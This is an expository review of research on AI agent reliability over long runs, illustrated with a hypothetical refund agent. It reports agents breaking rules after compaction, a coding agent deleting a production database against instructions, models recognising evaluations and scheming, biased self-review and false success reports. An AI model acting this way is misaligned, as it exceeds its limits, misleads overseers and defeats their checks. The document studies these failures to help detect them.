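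A good score on an instruction-hierarchy test is weak evidence that an agent will keep its goal over a long run. To test whether models that give priority to the system prompt also resist drift better, the researchers added a user message that directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several settings.

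The researchers repeated the main tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that the agent put in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients there are four such pairs, so putting one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones would give a score of 0.5.

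Most models recovered much better here than in the trading simulation. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think the models recovered better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention run length and the models' own values. A drift score measures how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, not whether that goal is good, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients first.

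The natural remedy is a clean handover, in which the new agent receives the goal, the current state of the work and the underlying records, but not the previous agent's transcript. Menon and colleagues advise monitoring the context that passes between agents, but they didn't test a clean handover. The same models showed almost no drift when they worked from the start, which suggests that the gain could be large. This comparison somewhat overstates the likely gain, because a model that starts from scratch has no bad investments to undo. In a clean handover, the retailer would pass on the returns policy, the open claims and the payment ledger, but leave out the old agent's messages to customers.

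### Rules that fade while still in the context

Smaller instructions can lose their effect in the same way as goals. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether an agent kept following eight formatting rules during a scripted software-debugging session. The agent read the rules in a policy file at turn 2. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, it had to write a long incident report to which all eight rules applied. Three rules were requirements, such as including the incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points.

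With Mistral Large 3, the share of reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but every report included the incident number. Imitation could explain the difference, because each reply with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while leaving out bullet points adds nothing to copy. Gamage thinks it more likely that the model gives the policy file less attention as the context grows, but acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out a role for imitation.

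The title overstates the results. Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule for only four of the 12 models. In those four, most of the decline came from the rule against bullet points, and in Mistral Large 3 also from a rule against code blocks. The ban on the word "however" held in at least 90% of reports. Two models often missed one of the requirements, a closing tag, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule at every depth. Nobody has shown that a spending limit would fade as a formatting rule does. Still, a monitor that checked only for a case number in each of the refund agent's messages could miss the agent breaking a prohibition.

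Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage calculated these intervals without restating the rules in the experiment, so their effect is untested. They are also too long for important rules, because by then an agent already breaks the rule half the time.

A rule can also change during a run. If a supervisor lowers the refund agent's limit from $500 to $300 on day 10, the history contains both figures. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where the agent acts on an old version even though the current one is in its context. Better search doesn't solve this, because the agent already has the information. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) similarly distinguishes having access to an instruction from still applying it.

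More reasoning didn't help either. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its score on 50 questions from 84% to 76%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Keeping an explicit record of the current state did help, so the retailer could give the agent a short table of current limits and replace the old value whenever a limit changes.

### How compaction deletes a rule

An agent can't follow a rule that is no longer in its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. The rule comes from a policy document or a stored memory, not from the system message. Early in the session, a user asks the agent to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and the agent refuses. It then reads files and calls tools until its history reaches the token limit.

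Compaction then summarizes the state of the task but leaves out the email rule, which is old and irrelevant to the current step. When the user repeats the same request, the agent sends the contract, even though it is still running the same model.

Chen measured this with nine tasks and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each task combined a rule with a later request that would break it, and a program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. No agent broke a rule with the full history in context. After one compaction, which summarizes the history, the violation rate was 30%. It was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. The rate was 38% when another model judged that the summary had lost the rule, and zero when it judged that the rule had survived.

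Further tests on GLM-5.1 showed that the missing rule caused the violations, not the length of the text. The agent obeyed the rule throughout a long uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because of the summaries it wrote. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules 53% of the time. A retailer that tests its agent thoroughly but has a cheaper model write the summaries could therefore miss the problem.

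The increase in violations also depended on the kind of rule. It was 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, but only 6 points for rules against actions such as deleting production data, which models often refuse to do anyway. The retailer's $500 limit is a company policy, and nothing in a model's training would lead it to apply that figure.

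Chen used deliberately short summaries, so the 30% figure may not apply to every product. Cutting the summaries from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised the rate further, to 78% after four rounds. A refund agent that compacted its history once a day would do about 30 rounds in a month.

Where the rule is stored matters most. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. For rules outside the system message, Chen proposes pinning, in which the scaffold keeps an exact copy of the rule outside the compacted history and reinserts it after every compaction. Pinning returned the violation rate to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents with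 pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

Pinning works only for a rule that a person or program has recognised as a rule and can quote. The supervisor's remark about shipping costs can be pinned only if the retailer has a way to mark it as a rule when the supervisor makes it.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3-flash. The researchers removed the rules from the summaries on purpose, so the study shows how agents behave without the rules, not how often summaries lose them. In ten simulated workplaces, agents without the rules took a forbidden action in 62% of runs, even though a permitted route to the same goal was open. The rate was 48% in the customer-refund task. Restoring the rules reduced the overall rate to 0%. In the four workplaces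 used to test compaction, the violation rate was 0% with summaries that kept the rules and 87% with summaries that omitted them.

In an earlier part of the study, which covered six other workplaces, agents that had the rules in full still took an available forbidden action in about 9% of runs. When the environment offered no such action, the rate was zero by definition, whatever the summary contained. This is a reason for the retailer to enforce the limit in the payment service as well as pin the rule.

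*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) distinguishes lost information that the agent can look up again from information that existed only in its history. If a summary drops the price of a coat, the refund agent can retrieve the order again, and a monitor may notice the repeated lookup. But no tool will return the supervisor's remark if the summary drops it, so the agent carries on without it and the number of lookups doesn't rise.

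### Mistakes that memory carries into later runs

An agent's notes carry over into each new session, including any mistakes in them. Suppose the photo upload fails for two days in week one, so the refund agent approves claims for damaged goods without pictures and records this as the way to handle such claims. The upload is then fixed, but each new session loads the note, and in week three the agent is still approving claims without pictures. Because each approval follows the stored procedure, the agent sees no reason to reconsider it.

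Ding and colleagues call this reuse of a once-correct procedure "skill shadowing". They note that agents don't usually retest a stored procedure before using it. In one benchmark they cite, agents kept their memory up to date with a changing environment well under 40% of the time on average.

Memory can also decay without any single bad entry. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) identifies four causes:

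- compression, when summarising removes detail
- interference, when stored items get in one another's way
- revision, when a value changes and the agent still answers with the old one
- maintenance, when somebody migrates the memory or replaces the model that manages it, and knowledge disappears

Each time an agent summarises its notes, it can change their meaning a little. "The customer slightly prefers store credit" might become "the customer prefers store credit" and then "offer store credit".

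To address this problem, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping an unchangeable log of what happened and periodically checking the working memory against it. Another proposal, the Agent Cognitive Compressor described in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), restricts what the agent may store. It replaces the replayed transcript with a compact record of goals, constraints, facts and uncertainties, which it updates at each turn. Both designs have much less measured support than pinning. A compact record can still contain a false fact, and a log helps only if something compares the memory with it.

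The retailer could attach to each note a source, a date and an expiry condition, such as "while the photo upload is down". It would also have to adjust the test described earlier, which uses a fresh copy of the agent. If the copy loads the old notes, it will repeat the old mistake, and the fault will seem to lie in the model or its instructions. Running the copy once with the notes and once without them would show whether memory is the cause.

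### A proposed taxonomy of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) sorts changes in groups of cooperating agents into three types. In semantic drift, agents gradually depart from the original intent, as when a financial agent's reports begin to stress opportunities instead of risks. In coordination drift, agents no longer divide and hand over work effectively. In behavioural drift, agents develop new habits, such as storing intermediate results in the conversation instead of in the memory tool. The types describe observable changes, not their causes, and a deleted rule could produce any of them.

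Rath's figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Semantic drift affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5%. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't serve as estimates for real agents. One of the remedies, compressing the agents' history at regular intervals, is the operation that deleted rules in Chen's experiments.

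Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures such as the choice and order of tools, the length of replies and the rate of human intervention. An index of 1 means perfect stability, and Rath counts an agent as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. No single measure has a weight above 0.10, so one could fall from perfect to zero and lower the index only from, say, 0.94 to 0.84, still well above the threshold. A refund agent that lost the rule about shipping costs would barely change the index, since it would use the same tools in the same order and pay out slightly more.

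## How decisions vary between runs, wordings and settings

The refund agent can decide the same claim differently on two occasions even if it has lost none of its rules and inherited no bad notes. A rerun, a customer's typo or a renamed field in the order database may be enough to change the decision. Unless the retailer knows how much decisions vary for reasons like these, it can't tell whether a new pattern is more than ordinary variation.

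### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues, whose four dimensions of reliability the first section introduced, measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The models worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA supplied 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and running code. In τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service, the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

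Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a third, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. In a fourth, the tools returned the same information in a different format, with renamed fields or 12-hour times instead of 24-hour ones. The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

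To calculate outcome consistency, let p be the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, the score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. This agent has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of solving the task five times in a row, but a 99.999% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A benchmark that counts the best of several attempts would therefore make the agent look almost perfect.

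Five runs is a small sample that tends to overstate the agent's consistency, because an unreliable agent sometimes gives the same result five times by luck. On average, five runs would give a score of 0.71 instead of 0.64 on the 90% task, and 0.2 instead of 0 on a task the agent passes half the time. The consistency figures in the study's early preprint are also unreliable, because it misstated the calculation.

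The study also measured how much the agent's actions, their order and their cost varied between runs. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% therefore gives a robustness of 0.9.

The confidence ratings yield two scores that are easy to confuse. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent solved got a higher rating than a task it failed. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every case and is right in 80% of them has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help staff choose which cases to check. A third score, the Brier score, combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence between 0 and 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure at 90% confidence has a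 squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.09 for a failure at 30%.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

### What improved in two years

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow choice of actions make consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open web does.

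Outcome consistency hardly changed. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Across runs, the agents chose similar kinds of actions but in different orders. For someone auditing refunds, an unusual sequence of steps is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

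Most models scored close to the maximum on tool faults and format changes, but the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error, and the chance that a retry works rises from 30% to 50% to 70%. If the test ran that way, the agent had to deal with an error on only about 2% of all calls. The format changes didn't include database migrations or new versions of a tool.

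Rewording the task hurt performance more than technical faults did, at least on GAIA, where accuracy fell sharply for several models. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most recent models. A misread request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to start an entirely different search.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, so newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to predict which tasks they will fail, improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and setting aside the least confident answers worked no better there than setting aside answers at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it worked somewhat better. τ-bench is the benchmark closest to the retailer's business,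 so the retailer shouldn't use the agent's confidence to decide which refunds a person reviews.

Newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, according to a GPT-4o judge that read the transcripts. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

A perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, which is one objection to measuring reliability separately. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy, as the first section noted, and the Princeton researchers expect harder benchmarks to keep it out of reach. Under the consistency formula, an agent with 75% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.25, if it solves every task three times out of four, to 1, if it always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks. At 95% accuracy the range is only 0.81 to 1. The objection is therefore weak for the agents in this study, but would be stronger for a narrow job in which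 an agent was already nearly always right. Even then it would not apply to rewording, since an accurate agent can depend on the phrasing of the test.

These results come from two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Each attempt had a limit of five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so the study shows how much agents vary at the start of their work but not whether that variation grows by day 20.

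### Steady errors and scattered errors

Consistency doesn't distinguish an agent that is reliably right from one that is reliably wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by dividing a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average:

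error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct refund is $100. An agent that always pays $110 has a bias of $10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100 and its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half is right on average, but its mean squared error is also 100. All of that error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A third agent that pays $100 or $120 with equal probability has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

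Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when an agent's total error falls. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, total error drops from 100 to 30, but error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The questions came from two multiple-choice exams, GPQA and MMLU, and a set of questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. To test agents, they used SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and a program tests the repair. Failing the same tests on every attempt counts as bias, and failing different tests each time counts as variance. For the exams, they replaced the squared distance with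 a measure suited to probabilities over answers, and two other versions of the formula gave similar results.

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and the number of actions in every setting. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split these at the median length and found clearly higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

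The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a synthetic task where small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The paper also draws on a survey in which people judged more intelligent entities, including animals and companies, to be less coherent. The survey is the weakest of the three results because it measures people's impressions rather than actual behaviour.

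Hägele and colleagues infer from these findings that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Disputes about the measure

This inference drew heavy criticism. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) pointed out that a model with very little variance could still count as highly incoherent if its bias was even smaller. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that the errors small models make through lack of ability don't help predict what a much more capable system would try to do, and that the paper's summary overemphasised the few experiments in which larger models were more incoherent.

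Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper. He replied that a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show up as bias, and that the link between task length and error-incoherence was extremely robust, though the link with model size was not. Another reply from the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for agreement between repeated attempts, and the paper now says "error-incoherence".

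The reply about wrong goals holds only if the model pursues the wrong goal while researchers are measuring it. RobertM noted that a deceptive model could look incoherent and friendly during the measurement. The data on exam questions and code repairs can't show whether a model would do this, so the paper is poor evidence about which dangers a far more capable system would pose.

Two further criticisms concern the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then be a property of the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms, each with its own remedy. Neither disputes the correlation, and the retailer needs only the correlation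 to decide which runs to check. If the refund agent took 10 steps on one claim and 60 on a similar one, the 60-step claim is the better one to run again.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating a decision shows how much it varies between runs. If the refund agent gets a certain claim right 90% of the time, five independent runs will disagree 41% of the time, and the claim can go to a person whenever they do. But if the agent misreads the returns policy the same way every time, all five runs will agree on the wrong answer. Goal drift can also cause this kind of consistent error, because copies of an agent that share a misleading history may all follow it.

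Combining runs has the same limit. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. For the third agent in the example above, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 100 to 10 but leave the squared bias at 100, so the average refund would still be about $110.

Finding that remaining error means checking decisions against a standard from outside the agent, such as the written policy, the payment ledger or a sample of claims that staff have decided themselves. The repeat runs also have to take place before payment or in a copy of the system, so that a retailer asking for five decisions on one refund doesn't pay it more than once.

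### Updates to models, tools and data

A test result describes one configuration of the agent. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, which leads to a mistake even though no component has failed on its own. The same could happen with the refund agent if the returns policy changed and the search tool still found the old version.

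The retailer may not know when its supplier has changed the model, because the supplier can release a new version under the same product name. Rabanser and colleagues warn that such an update can alter an agent's reliability without much effect on its accuracy. For example, accuracy could stay at 90% while the errors shift from torn coats to gift cards, and staff would keep checking the coat claims. The researchers recommend rerunning reliability tests automatically after updates and also at regular intervals, since the agent's environment can change even when the agent doesn't. Even a small edit to the instructions can change the agent's behaviour. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues would likewise treat each lasting change as a repair that needs new tests.

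The retailer could keep a fixed set of old claims with known answers and replay them every night in a test system. It would need several runs from before the update to measure how much the results normally vary. If the agent normally gets a claim right 90% of the time, a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Three or more failures in five runs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Among 200 such claims, though, one or two would fail that often by chance, so a change in the total number of failures is better evidence than a few individual cases. If the total does change, running the old model version with the new tools, where the old version is still available, would help show whether the model or the tools caused it.

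Rabanser and colleagues believe that tests like these could have given warning of several public failures. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite an instruction not to. They suggest that testing the agent with reworded versions of the instruction would have shown how consistently it obeyed. They reached this view in hindsight by matching each failure to two of their measures, and did not test the products involved.

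### Models that recognise a test

Replaying old claims is informative only if the agent treats them as it would live ones. Many models can tell an evaluation from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

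Early figures came from models' written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI reported that adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions.

Li and colleagues measured this ability directly by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking where each came from. On the discrimination scale used above, where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Asking every model the same questions, instead of the ones that suited it best, could lower a score by up to 0.08. All the models were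 more inclined to mistake transcripts written by Claude for real use.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) discusses the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

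Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internal activations whether it has recognised an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) found signs of the test setting in the activations of all six open-weight models it examined. These signs show that information about the setting is present, but not that the model has concluded from it, in a particular case, that it is being evaluated. To test whether activations reveal that conclusion, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the subject in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried on the model's activations could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

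The trained model is a limited guide to how agents behave. It marked nearly every MMLU question as a test, but almost nothing in two sets of agent tasks. In one of those sets, the original Qwen model had said it suspected it was being tested in 13.5% of its runs, so the lack of marks doesn't prove that the trained model took the tasks for real work.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. In several experiments, strengthening or weakening this awareness changed the model's safety-related behaviour, though the direction varied between models. In others, adding or removing written statements about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument"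 and cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

To check whether the setting matters for its own agent, the retailer can replay last week's live claims several times in the test system, using a copy of the agent with the same history and notes. If the live decisions differ from the test decisions more than the test runs differ from one another, something about the setting is affecting the agent. The agent may have recognized the test, or there may be an ordinary difference in the tools. Either way, the test results would overstate or understate the agent's reliability with customers, and the retailer would have to rely on checks of live decisions until it found the cause.

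## Why an agent's checks on itself miss its own errors

The cheapest way to check live decisions is to have the agent check its own. The refund agent could rate its confidence in each refund, reread the case before paying, or pass the case to a second copy of the same model. Each of these catches some errors, but whatever caused a mistake often affects the check too, so these checks are most likely to miss the agent's own errors.

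### The common-cause argument

Safety engineers use the term "common cause" when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose the returns policy allows 30 days from purchase, but the refund agent reads this as 30 days from delivery. It approves a late claim and then checks its decision. The check uses the same model, which will probably misread the policy the same way. The check may also use the same context, which could be missing a rule that a summary dropped. It may share the agent's assumptions too, such as that an old note saying the photo upload is down is still true.

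Suppose an agent decides 6,000 cases a month and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 300 errors. A check that misses 20% of errors, regardless of their cause, leaves 60 undetected, or 1% of all cases. If the check instead misses 80% of the agent's own errors, it leaves 240 undetected, or 4% of all cases.

Repeating the check doesn't help much. Let s be the share of errors whose cause also defeats the check, and suppose that the check misses 20% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

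s + (1 − s) × 0.2

which equals 80% when s is 0.75. Three rounds of checking would cut the misses among the other errors from 20% to 0.8% (0.2³), provided each round was independent. But the 225 errors with a shared cause would all remain, so the total would fall only from 240 to about 226. With no shared causes, three rounds would leave two or three errors.

### Ratings of its own work

In the Princeton tests, agents were severely overconfident on customer-service tasks, and for most models low confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong. A confidence rating can flag a case where the agent has a reason for doubt, such as a blurred photograph, but it won't flag a misread policy, because the agent doesn't know it has made a mistake.

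A model's rating of its work also depends on where in the conversation it gives the rating. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work under different layouts. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated its work in the same reply that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

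In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated their correctness, and the benchmark's own tests showed which fixes worked. Discrimination, the measure used in the Princeton tests, was 0.99 when models gave the rating in a new conversation, 0.92 when they gave it after a follow-up question, and 0.89 when they gave it in the same reply as the fix. A failing fix therefore got a higher rating than a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same reply. The bias raised the ratings of failing fixes most, and those are the fixes a check needs to catch.

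Judgements of risk also shifted. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after disclosing them itself. Equally large shifts toward higher risk were five to ten times rarer.

Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. In the software experiment, the bias largely disappeared when the model rated another model's fixes in the same layout, and discrimination stayed at 0.99. A retailer that tested self-review on other agents' mistakes could therefore measure 0.99 but get 0.89 in live use.

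Khullar and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, in short interactions. They didn't test long runs or compacted histories, so the size of the bias after weeks of work is unknown.

### Review by a fresh copy

Moving the review to a new conversation is an easy way to avoid self-attribution bias, but the reviewer still has the same weights and can favour the model's own work for another reason. Research on self-preference, summarised by Khullar and colleagues, found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this ability was linked to preferring it. A second study traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher marks to text they find predictable. The text is just as familiar to the model in a new conversation.

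*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh and same-session reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported problems that were real.

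| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

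Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance. The paper's first version claimed a lead over all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. The comparison is also weaker because the fresh sessions reviewed the Korean material in English, while the others reviewed it in Korean.

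This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the stronger effect that Khullar and colleagues found. Self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own output, so Song's test, which used planted errors rather than mistakes the model made while working, may understate the benefit of a fresh session. The test also shows that this benefit can be limited, since every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, at least according to the automatic matching used to score them.

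A fresh copy can catch a slip that the agent would defend, such as a wrong amount in an otherwise sound decision. It is unlikely to catch a misreading of the policy that comes from the weights they share, or a rule missing from the agent's summary if it works from that summary too. The retailer should give it the policy, the claim and the payment ledger instead. A different model would have different weights, but different models' errors also overlap.

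### Reflection and retry

In reflection, a model criticises its own answer and then tries again. Early results were discouraging. According to Song, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues the same year found no convincing cases of successful self-correction using feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

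Reflection can add errors because most of the decisions it reviews are right. Suppose the refund agent reconsiders all its decisions, corrects a fifth of its errors and reverses 2% of its correct decisions. The corrections lower its error rate from 5% to 4%, but the reversals add 1.9 percentage points, raising it to 5.9%.

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* measured how often models failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. The failure rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found the same pattern in models' reasoning.

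*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended this comparison to agents that use tools. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, contains 968 dialogues across 10 domains and 88 tool interfaces, with errors planted on both the user's and the assistant's side. Models diagnose errors in someone else's dialogue in the critique task, then have to detect and repair their own earlier mistakes in the self-reflection task. The 12 models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at self-reflection than at critique. Some of that drop may be because self-reflection also requires repairing the mistake.

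An agent that notices something has gone wrong must also work out where and why. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether a run had gone wrong, where, and why. The models misjudged whether a run had gone wrong in only 6% of cases, but both got all three answers right in fewer than 30%. An agent that knows a refund went wrong but blames the payment service instead of its own misreading of the policy will probably repeat the mistake on the next attempt.

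Open-ended work makes reflection even harder. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models wrote scientific test questions under fixed rules, then criticised and revised them. They often produced no valid questions at first, and reflection brought only modest gains. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

These experiments prompted the models to reflect, but *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured what an agent corrected without prompting. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of long tool-using tasks and had GPT-5.6 Terra mark each wrong step and whether the agent later recovered from it. About 84% of runs contained an error, and the agent recovered from 19% of its wrong steps. On the customer-service benchmark, it recovered from every error in only 3% of the runs that contained errors. A stronger model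 would probably do better, and the figures depend on GPT-5.6 Terra's judgement of what counts as an error.

### Reports of completed work

A person may read only the agent's closing message. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program checked whether each conversation ended with the right changes in the database. Advani called a failed conversation a "false success" if the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action and did not admit a problem.

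False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The agents failed 22% of the retail tasks, so in about one retail conversation in ten, the agent failed but reported success. Across all tasks, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for one model to 79% for another. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. This method can overcount false successes, because an agent may truthfully report one action in a task that failed for another reason.

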